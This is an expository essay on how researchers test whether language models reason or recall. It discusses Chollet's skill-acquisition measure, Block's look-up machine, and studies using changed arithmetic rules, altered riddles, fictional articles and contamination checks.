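Researchers have tried several ways to establish that test inputs fall outside a model's training distribution. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a small language model from scratch on simple stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no spelling mistakes, so misspelled words are almost guaranteed to be out of distribution. *OODBench* (2026) instead estimates how much of a set of unusual images overlaps with the training data of open models that handle both images and text. It concludes, with 95% confidence, that the overlap is at most 5% for at least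 90% of such models. Outsiders can't make this estimate for a model whose training data are secret.

Standard corrections adjust only for differences between old and new data that researchers can observe. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) accept that some differences will remain hidden. They assume how strongly these could matter and calculate how badly the model might perform in the worst case. This is more honest than ignoring the hidden differences, although somebody still has to choose the assumed strength.

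"Out of distribution" has an exact meaning when researchers control the training data. For other models, a tester can still make a more modest claim by naming a specific change, explaining why few training texts would contain it, and comparing accuracy with and without it. For example, the tester might ask a model to calculate someone's tax under a country's real rates, and then under newly invented rates. If the two questions are equally hard but accuracy drops on the second, the tester can conclude, without knowing what was in the training data, that the model was relying on something tied to the real rates.

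A steady score is harder to interpret, because the web also contains many tax exercises with made-up rates. Testing only on material written after training ended ensures that the model hasn't seen the exact text, but the material can still contain problems like those it saw in training.

Length and complexity are the easiest differences from the training data to establish without access to that data. A tester who randomly generates two 500-digit numbers to multiply can be practically certain that nobody has published that problem, and fairly confident that few people have published a worked solution to any problem that long.

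## Why unfamiliar problems are taken as the core test

Many AI researchers treat unfamiliar problems as the main test of reasoning rather than as one test among many. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A right answer can come from memory, from a shortcut or from reasoning.
2. Problems that resemble the training data can't show which of these produced the answer.
3. Unfamiliar problems can, because memory and shortcuts fail on them.
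4. Systems in real use have to deal with unfamiliar problems.

So performance on unfamiliar problems is the best measure of reasoning. The claims about misleading answers are well supported, but those about what unfamiliar problems reveal and how often they come up in practice need some qualification.

### How a right answer can mislead

ConceptARC is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the grid is a row of coloured cells and the answer is the colour in the middle.

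Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave these puzzles to three reasoning models, with each colour written as a digit, and asked for the rule as well as the answer. For the row of cells, Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to sort the rarest digits and return the second smallest. This rule fitted the examples and produced the right answer, even though the digits were arbitrary colour labels whose order meant nothing.

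About 27% of the correct answers from OpenAI's o3 came with a rule that missed the intended idea or didn't fit the examples, compared with about 7% of people's correct answers. The comparison is rough because the researchers couldn't classify about another 19% of people's rules, and people saw colours while o3 saw digits.

A system can also get many answers right from memory. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) describes a table that stores every situation a system has met and the right response to each. In a new situation, the system returns the response stored for the most similar old one. Chollet argues that with unlimited examples, a system with such a table could master any video game. It would also handle new moments in the game, since each would closely resemble a stored one. A high score would show only that the stored situations covered the game densely.

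According to Samiei and colleagues, early reasoning benchmarks made this problem worse because they often marked only the final answer. Models also did worse on hard problems than people expected from their scores on easy ones. Samiei and colleagues take this as a sign that exposure to similar problems may have inflated the scores on the easy ones.

### What an unfamiliar problem rules out

A problem that resembles nothing in the training data rules out simple recall, but it exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut gives a wrong answer on it. Claude's rule about the second-smallest digit worked on a new grid. A tester would need a grid in which the middle colour had, say, the largest digit to expose the rule.

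One remedy is to test each rule many times. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles of this type with ten test grids each, and gave them to models whose weights are public. The best average score was 63.5%, from Qwen3.5-27B, but every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. So on the puzzles where Qwen3.5-27B made at least one mistake, it got more than half of the grids right on average. A test with one grid per puzzle would have counted many of these puzzles as solved. The model may have had a wrong rule that often worked, or it may have had the right rule and sometimes made mistakes applying it. The scores alone don't show which.

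Whether the claim about real use holds depends on the use. Chollet accepts that skill at a task is a perfectly good measure if people want the system only for that exact task. Someone who buys a chess program doesn't care whether it can learn backgammon. A lot of paid work is also fairly predictable. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) argues that current reasoning models can automate work in any field where their training coverage is good and a program can check the answers exactly. Chollet co-founded the foundation, which runs reasoning tests based on his theory.

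However, a task can change after the system has learned it. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, Chollet notes, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. The rules were the same, but the opponents did things the program had not met in training. Drivers, customers and criminals also adapt to the systems they deal with.

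### Block's look-up machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block asked whether behaviour alone could ever show that a system is intelligent. He argued against the view that responding sensibly to anything a person might say is enough. He imagined a machine that could do this for an hour, the length of his imaginary Turing test, without thinking.

A huge team of programmers lists every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and in which at least one party always responds sensibly. To keep the answers consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. They store the list in the machine. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C,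 picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues this way until the hour is up.

Block concludes that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The brilliance of the games isn't evidence that the man is brilliant. So whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

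Block's argument doesn't require an intelligent system to think like a person. He says it would be chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent merely because their minds worked differently. His argument rules out only one way of producing behaviour.

The obvious objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. He uses an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences. If an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*.

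That reply works against a definition, but a tester has to judge a real system, which has limited storage. A language model with a trillion 16-bit weights stores 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, far too few for a table of this size. If it answers freely chosen questions sensibly for an hour, it must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. Behaviour can therefore be strong evidence about how a system works when the tester also knows roughly how much the system can store.

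Fluent conversation is still weak evidence against a mixture of memory and shortcuts. Block suggests that a smaller table combined with a "bag of tricks" might hold a conversation about as well as most people do, given how often people get bored or lose track. The tricks came from a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist. If someone mentioned their father, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of him. This mixture is a much more realistic worry about language models than the complete table.

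Some critics have tried to save the behavioural view. The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid searches that grow exponentially, and one could add this requirement to the definition. Block answers that this concedes his point, because the requirement is about internal processing. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. But it is hard to see what behaviour within the hour could show this. The machine couldn't discuss this week's news, but neither could an intelligent castaway. Telling the machine the news wouldn't help either, because its table already covers every way of doing so.

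Block's machine also shows why "unfamiliar" needs a careful definition. The machine has not encountered the judge or the questions before, but its programmers have prepared an answer to every question.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In his account of intelligence, Chollet distinguishes *system-centric* generalisation, in which a situation is new to the system, from *developer-aware* generalisation, in which it is also new to the system's developers. Suppose a programmer studies a type of puzzle from an intelligence test, works out how to solve it and writes the method into a program. The program will solve puzzles of that type that it has never seen, but the programmer did the generalising.

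People tend to overlook the difference between skill and intelligence because skill is a good sign of intelligence in a person. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. This inference fails for Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, because its methods worked only for chess and similar board games.

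Chollet argues that developers can raise a system's skill as much as they like by building in knowledge or adding training data. He therefore defines intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*, or how much skill a system gains for a given amount of experience and built-in knowledge. He also divides generalisation into levels.

| Level | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cases with no uncertainty | A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible continuation |
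| Local, or "robustness" | New cases from a known distribution | An image classifier that sorts new photographs of cats and dogs |
| Broad, or "flexibility" | Situations its makers couldn't foresee, within a broad type of activity | A robot that makes coffee in a kitchen it has never entered |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | People |

Chollet's "robustness" is a lower standard than Oltramari's. A system that behaves robustly in *novel* situations, as Oltramari requires, would have at least what Chollet calls "flexibility". In 2019 Chollet thought that even the most advanced AI systems had probably not reached that level. Driverless taxis have since become a serious candidate for having reached it.

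Even extreme generalisation has limits. Chollet compares the mind to the body, which evolved for running on the savanna and can also swim across a lake or climb Mount Everest, but would die on Venus. He thinks human intelligence is general in this limited sense, so any measure of intelligence has to specify a range of tasks.

### Chollet's formula

The formula measures information by the length of computer programs. Let H(s) be the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces s, and let H(s | t) be the length of the shortest program that produces s when it can use t for free. The other symbols are:

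- S, the shortest program that performs the task with the required skill.
- R, the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations.
- I₀, the system before training, and Iₜ, the system at step t.
- dₜ, the data that the system receives at step t.

*Generalisation difficulty* is the share of the solution that is still missing when one has both the system's starting state and the best summary of its training:

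GD = H(S | R, I₀) / H(S)

(Chollet describes GD as the share that these "explain", but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained, which also fits his discussion of it.) If the simplest rule that works in training also works in the test, GD is 0.

*Priors* are the share of the solution that the system contains at the start:

P = [H(S) − H(S | I₀)] / H(S)

*Experience* is the relevant information in each step's data that the system doesn't yet have, added up over all steps:

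E = Σₜ [H(S | Iₜ) − H(S | Iₜ, dₜ)] / H(S)

Repeating a lesson adds to E only if the learner did not absorb it the first time, so E can be greater than 1 for a slow learner.

Intelligence is then the average, over all tasks in the chosen range, of

ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E)

Here θ is the required skill and ω is the value people place on reaching it. The sum covers every course of training, C, that leads the system to this skill, and p(C) is its probability. A system that reaches the required skill only half the time therefore gets less credit.

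A task can have generalisation difficulty because a simple rule that fits the training data, though usually a good bet, can fail on new cases. Chollet gives an example with three points on a line. In training, −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if the number is greater than 0", but it fails on the test point, −0.1, which is labelled "true". A longer program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right. This doesn't contradict the Occam bound, which covers only new cases from the training distribution and gives only a weak guarantee after two examples.

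### Two learners compared

Suppose the shortest program that plays a new card game well is 1,000 bits long, and two systems both learn to play at that level. One starts with little knowledge of card games but learns quickly. The other starts with a lot of built-in knowledge but has to see most things more than once. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Quick learner | Well-prepared learner |
|---|---|---|
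| Relevant bits at the start | 100 | 600 |
| Priors, P | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Bits still missing, given the best training rule | 500 | 200 |
| Generalisation difficulty, GD | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Relevant bits received in training, counting repeats | 900 | 900 |
| Experience, E | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| GD / (P + E) | 0.50 | 0.13 |

The two systems would tie in a card tournament, but the quick learner scores almost four times as high on Chollet's measure. If the well-prepared system had absorbed everything the first time, it would have needed only 400 bits of experience. Its P + E would then be 1.0, the same as the quick learner's, and its score would rise to 0.20. That is still lower than the quick learner's score, because the well-prepared system's designers had left it less to work out.

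No program can compute H in general, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than for scoring systems. Chollet draws practical rules from it. Test tasks should be new to developers as well as to their systems, and nobody should be able to improve a score by generating endless practice material. Testers should compare only systems with similar built-in knowledge. For comparisons with people, he would limit that knowledge to what infants seem to have, such as a basic grasp of objects, agents with goals, small numbers and geometry.

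Language models don't fit easily into this scheme. A model's experience covers much of the internet if it is counted from before training, but all of that becomes built-in knowledge if the count starts when the model first sees the test. An adult who takes the test also has decades of experience, which Chollet tries to make irrelevant by avoiding words, symbols and familiar objects.

Chollet's definition of intelligence is open to dispute. *On a measure of intelligence (2024)*, written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful, not that it is the one true definition. Oltramari's definition of high-level reasoning doesn't mention efficiency, so one can accept unfamiliar problems as the main test without accepting Chollet's measure.

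### Failure for the wrong reason

A model may fail an unfamiliar problem because of how it is presented. Beger and colleagues also gave their models the ConceptARC puzzles as pictures. Using programming tools, o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles as text but 29.2% as pictures, while people, who always saw pictures, solved 73%. But o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the picture puzzles. The gap was wider for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which solved 5.8% and stated the intended rule for 23.5%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so they could find the intended rule and still draw the wrong answer.

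Limited memory can cause similar failures. Most people know how to multiply two ten-digit numbers but can't do it in their heads, and nobody concludes that they don't understand multiplication.

Testers can deal with much of this by giving the same problem in several formats, allowing notes and asking the system to state the rule. Even so, failure on an unfamiliar problem is generally weaker evidence than success, since a system can fail for many reasons unrelated to reasoning. Such failures can still count against a system, because Oltramari's definition requires robust behaviour. A robot that works out the right rule but drops the cups because it misjudged the size of the table has not behaved robustly.

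### Can training make everything familiar?

Chollet's table of stored situations suggests another objection. If developers train a model on enough varied problems, anything a tester invents may resemble something in the training data. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this can happen even when the test questions are secret. A developer asks a model to invent puzzles like the published examples and solve them, checks the solutions with a program, and trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, the model may need little or no adaptation to solve a secret one.

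The foundation believes that this happened, deliberately or not, with its first two sets of puzzles. Its evidence includes a reasoning trace in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to digits by the colours the foundation's puzzles use, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the test's name. The trace shows that the model had been exposed to such puzzles, but not how much of its success depended on that exposure.

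The foundation responds by making its secret tests different in kind from anything public. This works until developers train on the new kind too. A test of novelty therefore goes out of date, unlike a test of arithmetic, and a score means little without knowing its date and what the developers had seen.

The objection is overstated if it means that *every* problem can become familiar. Possible conversations quickly outnumber the examples in any training set, as Block's figure of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ shows, and one can always set a longer multiplication problem. But when a model has enough experience that most users' problems are familiar to it, those users have little reason to complain.

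### Human failures and the value of efficiency

People also fail at unfamiliar problems. Most of Gick and Holyoak's participants missed the link between the fortress story and the tumour problem. Chollet notes that people are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but when asked for the *longest* route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point.

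Using unfamiliar problems as the core test requires only the claim that a system reasons better if it handles more kinds of them, or handles them more reliably. It doesn't require treating any failure as disqualifying, a standard that would rule out people too. Human scores on the same problems provide a scale for interpreting a system's scores. They also help identify bad tests, since a puzzle that most people fail to solve may just be unclear.

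When the goal is a single result that people can check, the efficiency of learning to produce it matters only for the budget. A correct mathematical proof is equally valid however much text and computing power went into finding it. Chollet's concession about chess programs applies here too.

Efficiency matters more when experience is scarce or dangerous. A car that has to crash a thousand times to learn to handle black ice is no use, however well it drives afterwards. Chollet mentions that a measure could also include the risk a system takes and the energy, time and computing power it uses. So the objection is right that efficiency isn't a universal standard, but it doesn't hold for systems that have to learn while they work.

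### Judging the steps

Since a right answer may be reached in the wrong way, a tester could check how it was reached. Samiei and colleagues recommend judging the steps of a solution as well as the answer. In Beger and colleagues' study, for example, a team member compared each rule with the one the puzzle's designers had in mind, and a colleague reviewed the decision. When four people independently classified the same 192 rules, any two of them agreed about 85% of the time. That is decent agreement, but the method is slow and depends on judgement.

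The written rule also has to reflect what the model did. Beger and colleagues found that the answer matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they checked. This is reassuring for these puzzles, but it doesn't prove that the model used the rule, and other experiments give less reason to trust chains of thought. Using an unintended rule isn't necessarily bad reasoning. Beger and colleagues don't count such rules as errors, and they point out that scientists may want models to find unfamiliar patterns.

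Mondorf and colleagues instead examined the models' internal representations of puzzles, and found that these grouped together by what happens to the objects, such as recolouring, removing or moving them. Puzzles about moving objects were often close together even when their rules were quite different. The groups matched ideas such as "inside and outside" less well. This is evidence that the models had formed general categories, though a model can have a useful category and still apply it badly.

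Judging the steps of a solution is a good supplement to testing with unfamiliar problems, but it can't replace them, because a student can recite a flawless proof from memory.

### Judging breadth

Another approach is to test many abilities and add up the results. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter summarised some 70 definitions of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Chollet objects that a long list of known tasks still measures skill, because developers can prepare for each task separately.

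*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers the most detailed version of this approach. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test covers ten abilities drawn from a leading theory of human intelligence, each worth 10% of the total score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

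On-the-spot reasoning is close to Oltramari's idea. Hendrycks and colleagues define this reasoning as controlling attention deliberately but flexibly to solve new problems that learned habits alone can't solve, and they divide it into five parts.

| Part | Marks available | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Induction (finding an underlying rule) | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Working out what others know or believe | 2 | 0 | 2 |
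| Planning | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Adaptation (finding a sorting rule from feedback) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three marks that GPT-5 missed were for finding an unstated rule, the part of the ability closest to generalising from experience. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5, so the pattern may not hold today.

Hendrycks and colleagues' framework counts common sense as general knowledge rather than on-the-spot reasoning. One of its sample common-sense questions, "What happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete?", closely resembles Oltramari's example of high-level reasoning. GPT-4 got full marks for common sense but zero for on-the-spot reasoning. Treating common sense as knowledge is probably right for a model that has read about many broken bottles.

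Because the ten abilities carry equal marks, a system that couldn't solve a single new problem could still score 90%. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, calls the framework a major improvement on narrow tests but objects that it treats intelligence as "a flat checklist". His example is a system that is fast but can't retain anything from one session to the next. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an arithmetic mean, so a high score in one ability makes up for a low score in another. But multiplying the scores instead would give GPT-5 a total of zero, because it scored nothing for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that the total can mislead and recommend reporting all ten scores.

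That zero shows a gap in the usual tests of novelty, which normally give a model a new problem in one sitting, with everything it needs in front of it. A model could do well on every such problem and still have to relearn the same things in the next session. Oltramari's definition is about knowledge gained from experience, which for a person includes experience from earlier days. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers often use a strong ability to hide a missing one, for example by giving a model that can't store new memories a very long text to consult.

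The breadth approach gives on-the-spot reasoning only a tenth of the marks, but testers still need slightly unfamiliar questions to trust the scores on the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues note that companies sometimes train on material very similar to the tests, and they advise testers to reword questions or use similar but distinct ones.

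## Familiar problems with changed details

An easy way to create an unfamiliar problem is to change a detail of a famous one so that it looks similar but has a different answer. As with the invented tax rates, researchers then compare a model's accuracy on the two versions. If the versions are equally hard, a model that has memorised the original answer, or uses a method that works only for the original, should do worse on the changed one. Winograd schemas also depend on a small change of wording, but in these tests the original is well known and the changed version is new.

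### What a drop in accuracy shows

A drop suggests that a model relies on something specific to the originals, but it doesn't reveal how much. Suppose a model gets 90% of the originals right and 60% of the changed problems, and the two sets are equally hard. Let m be the share of originals whose answers it remembers, and r its accuracy when it has to work an answer out. Its accuracy on the originals is then

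m + (1 − m)r = 0.90

If the memories do no harm on the changed problems, the model has to reason through all of them, so r = 0.60 and m = 0.75. If the memories always lead to a wrong answer, the model can solve only the problems whose answers it hasn't memorised, so (1 − m)r = 0.60, which gives m = 0.30 and r = 0.86. The same 30-point drop is therefore consistent with either a mediocre reasoner that remembers three quarters of the answers or a good reasoner that remembers three in ten and gets those problems wrong when the details change.

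A drop can also have more ordinary explanations. The changed problems may be harder, the model may misunderstand the change, or the test may be too small to distinguish a real drop from chance.

### Addition in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested four language models of the time on 11 tasks whose rules they had changed. In one task, the models had to add two-digit numbers in base 9, where the highest digit is 8 and addition carries at nine instead of ten. For example, 35 + 46 is 81 in base 10 but 82 in base 9. The procedure is otherwise the one children learn at school.

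To check whether a model understood a new rule, the researchers also asked a much simpler question that depended on it, such as which number comes next in base 9. The table shows some of GPT-4's results when it was prompted to think step by step.

| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule, accuracy | Simple check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
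| Predicting what a Python program outputs | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |

GPT-4 usually passed the simple check, so misunderstanding the rule explains only part of the drop. Its chess score was close to the 50% that guessing would give.

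Familiarity explains the order of GPT-4's scores better than difficulty does. GPT-4 scored higher in base 16 (74.0%) than in base 9, even though base 16 has six more digits than base 10 to keep track of. Programmers use base 16 all the time but hardly ever use base 9.

GPT-4 did more than recite, though. After 16 worked examples, it got 88.4% of the base-9 sums right, compared with 99.9% in base 10. Models that did well under the usual rules also tended to do well under the changed ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that a model can both reason and recite, which seems right. They didn't test people, but suspected that people could adapt to the new rules given enough time.

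### School arithmetic with new numbers and useless facts

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made smaller changes in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, into templates and filled each with 50 different combinations of names and numbers. In a second experiment, they added a fact that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, because the smaller ones still count. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five and answered 185.

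| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant fact added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 language models, and most scored lower when the problems had new names and numbers. The researchers suggested that language models copy reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason logically.

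The results from changing the numbers in the questions did not support that strong a conclusion. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models and took into account that 50 versions of one question are not 50 independent questions. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The new questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after allowing for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the drops they reported would not be significant under a different test that other researchers prefer.

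A drop that is not statistically significant can still be real. With 100 original questions, a score of 90% has a standard error of about three points, so the experiment could easily miss a small effect. With that much uncertainty, o1-preview's loss of 3.3 points may also be due to chance.

The results with irrelevant facts are much better evidence, because luck can't plausibly explain a drop from 85% to 18%. However, they test a slightly different ability, that of ignoring information. School problems rarely include a number that the solver doesn't need, so a model may have learned to use every number it is given, a shortcut that fails when the distribution changes.

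Długosz and colleagues left out the irrelevant facts and retested only open models with fewer than 30 billion weights. The most useful evidence about newer systems comes from newer tests built on the same idea.

### Riddles without the trick

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, removed the trick from 30 riddles they found online. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. How is this possible? The answer is that his horse is named Sunday. In the changed version, he rides out on Monday, and the answer is just that Monday comes after Sunday.

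Nine models answered each of the 60 questions ten times. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. Another language model marked the answers, and its marks agreed closely with those of a person who checked 240 of them. The researchers also gave 100 adults six questions each, three of each kind, with no time limit.

The models averaged 84.9% on genuine riddles and 50.7% on the changed ones. People did better on the changed riddles, scoring 80.5% compared with 50.5% on the genuine ones. The last column of the table shows how many of the 30 genuine riddles each model could reproduce almost word for word after seeing the first 40% of its text.

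| | Genuine riddles | Trick removed | Riddles reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
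| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | – |

About 91% of the models' mistakes on the changed riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. Judging by the human scores, the changed versions are probably easier for anyone who doesn't already know the riddle, so greater difficulty can't explain why the models scored lower on them.

The more accurately a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the changed version. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of success by 1.43 on the genuine riddle and by 0.76 on the changed one. This is stronger evidence than the drop alone, because it connects a model's recall of a particular riddle to its mistakes on the changed version.

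But Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and scored 51 points higher on the changed versions, so a model that has memorised a riddle can evidently still detect changes to it.

Fascendini and colleagues report that no model used extended thinking. They switched it off for Qwen3.5, whose thinking kept exceeding the time limit, and left the other models on their default settings. The scores therefore don't show how well these models would do with extended thinking.

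The comparison with people is also less fair than it looks. The researchers excluded eight of the 600 human answers because the participant already knew the riddle, so nearly everyone else was seeing the riddles for the first time. People who know the cowboy riddle by heart might also answer "the horse" before noticing the word "Monday". A few of the marking rules are debatable. For example, the only accepted answer to "when is the end of Christmas?" is 25 December, but some people celebrate Christmas for twelve days.

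### Real and invented facts

The changed riddles are traps, because the remembered answer is usually wrong. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) removed familiar facts without setting a trap. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictional versions of each article, with invented people, places, dates and quantities. The text contained the information needed to answer, except for some questions that tested whether a model would admit that the information was missing.

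The researchers took care to keep the versions equally hard. Casualty figures still had to add up, events had to stay in order, and numbers had to stay near their original values so that details such as lifespans stayed realistic. They searched the web to make sure that the invented names didn't already exist. An AI agent drafted the material, and 15 people reviewed it and corrected nearly half of the questions and answers.

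All nine models did worse on the fictional articles when a question required reasoning and its answer depended on the replaced details. The drops ranged from 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points, and all were statistically significant. Across all questions, including those that required no reasoning and those whose answers stayed the same, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.7% to 92.3%. That is still high for fictional text, but its error rate rose from 4.3% to 7.7%.

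When the models got a reasoning question about a fictional article wrong, their answer matched the real-world answer only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time. So they were not simply repeating the real facts, and familiarity helped them in some less direct way.

The models also did worse on questions that only required finding a changed fact in the text, significantly so in six of the nine cases. GPT-OSS-20B lost 7.0 points on these questions and the same on the reasoning questions. Some of the difficulty may therefore come from keeping track of unfamiliar names and dates rather than from drawing conclusions from them.

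Articles that mixed real and invented details were harder still. Accuracy fell until the researchers had replaced about half the details, then partly recovered as they replaced more. Tighidet and colleagues attribute this to conflict between the text and what the model has learned about the remaining real names, which doesn't arise when the whole article is invented.

### How much of the test was in the training data?

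*Contamination* is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It could explain why models do better on original problems than on altered versions. Outsiders usually can't inspect the training data, so they have to look for indirect signs.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, looked for three such signs in MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They first searched the web for 513 of the questions, and counted a question as contaminated if the results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. 13.8% of the questions met both conditions. Requiring both guards against counting pages that merely discuss the same topic. However, this method can count questions that are online but not in a model's training data, and can miss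 questions that were paraphrased in the training data.

The researchers then had GPT-4o reword 100 questions to describe the main people or things instead of naming them. The average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. But the new questions may be harder, because working out what a description refers to is an extra step. GPT-4o was the only model whose score didn't fall, perhaps because it had written the new versions.

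Finally, they hid either a word in the question or one of the wrong answers, and asked the models to restore it. They found signs of memorisation in 72.5% of cases on average. This figure is probably much too high, because they compared the models' success at restoring words with the chance of picking the right word at random from the whole vocabulary. Language models are trained to predict words from their context, so they can beat chance without having memorised the question. A fair comparison would use questions that no model could have seen.

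DeepSeek-R1 scored 29% on the original questions, barely better than guessing among four options, and failed to restore a single hidden word in 513 attempts. Reddy M and Karmakar interpret this as an unusual form of memorisation, but an error in recording the model's answers seems more likely.

The paper's estimate that contamination adds about four points to MMLU scores isn't a measurement either, but the product of accuracy, the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4. The paper gives good reason to believe that many MMLU questions are online, but little idea of how much this raises any model's score. The riddle experiment measured less contamination but used that measurement better, by checking whether recall of each riddle predicted success on both versions.

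### Why models miss the change

The most popular explanation is that models retrieve an answer when they should be reasoning. This fits the riddle results well, especially the finding that better recall made mistakes on the changed version more likely, but it fits the MemoReason results badly, because the models hardly ever gave the remembered fact. GPT-4's improvement after a few base-9 examples also suggests that it had a general method for addition but didn't apply it reliably.

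A more charitable explanation is that the model treats the changed details as a mistake. Someone who asks how a cowboy could arrive on Sunday, stay one night and leave on Monday may well have misremembered the riddle. If 80 of every 100 people who ask this question meant to ask the original and 20 changed it on purpose, explaining the horse's name would satisfy most of them. The best reply would answer the question as written and mention the famous version, but the prompt allowed only one definitive answer.

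Fascendini and colleagues consider a similar objection, that it is reasonable to expect a trick because riddle-like questions nearly always have one. They reply that the model still hasn't checked whether this question needs one. Their experiment can't fully settle the matter, because a model could give the same answer whether it overlooked the change or noticed it and assumed it was a mistake.

However, while some of the riddle errors might come from models assuming that a word was mistyped, this can't explain all of them. In another riddle, three girls share one umbrella and stay dry because it isn't raining. The changed version gives them three umbrellas and describes the walk as rainy, which nobody would type by accident. Assumed typos are also unlikely to explain the results from Wu and colleagues, who stated their new rules openly, or from MemoReason, whose questions were about a text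 that the model had in front of it.

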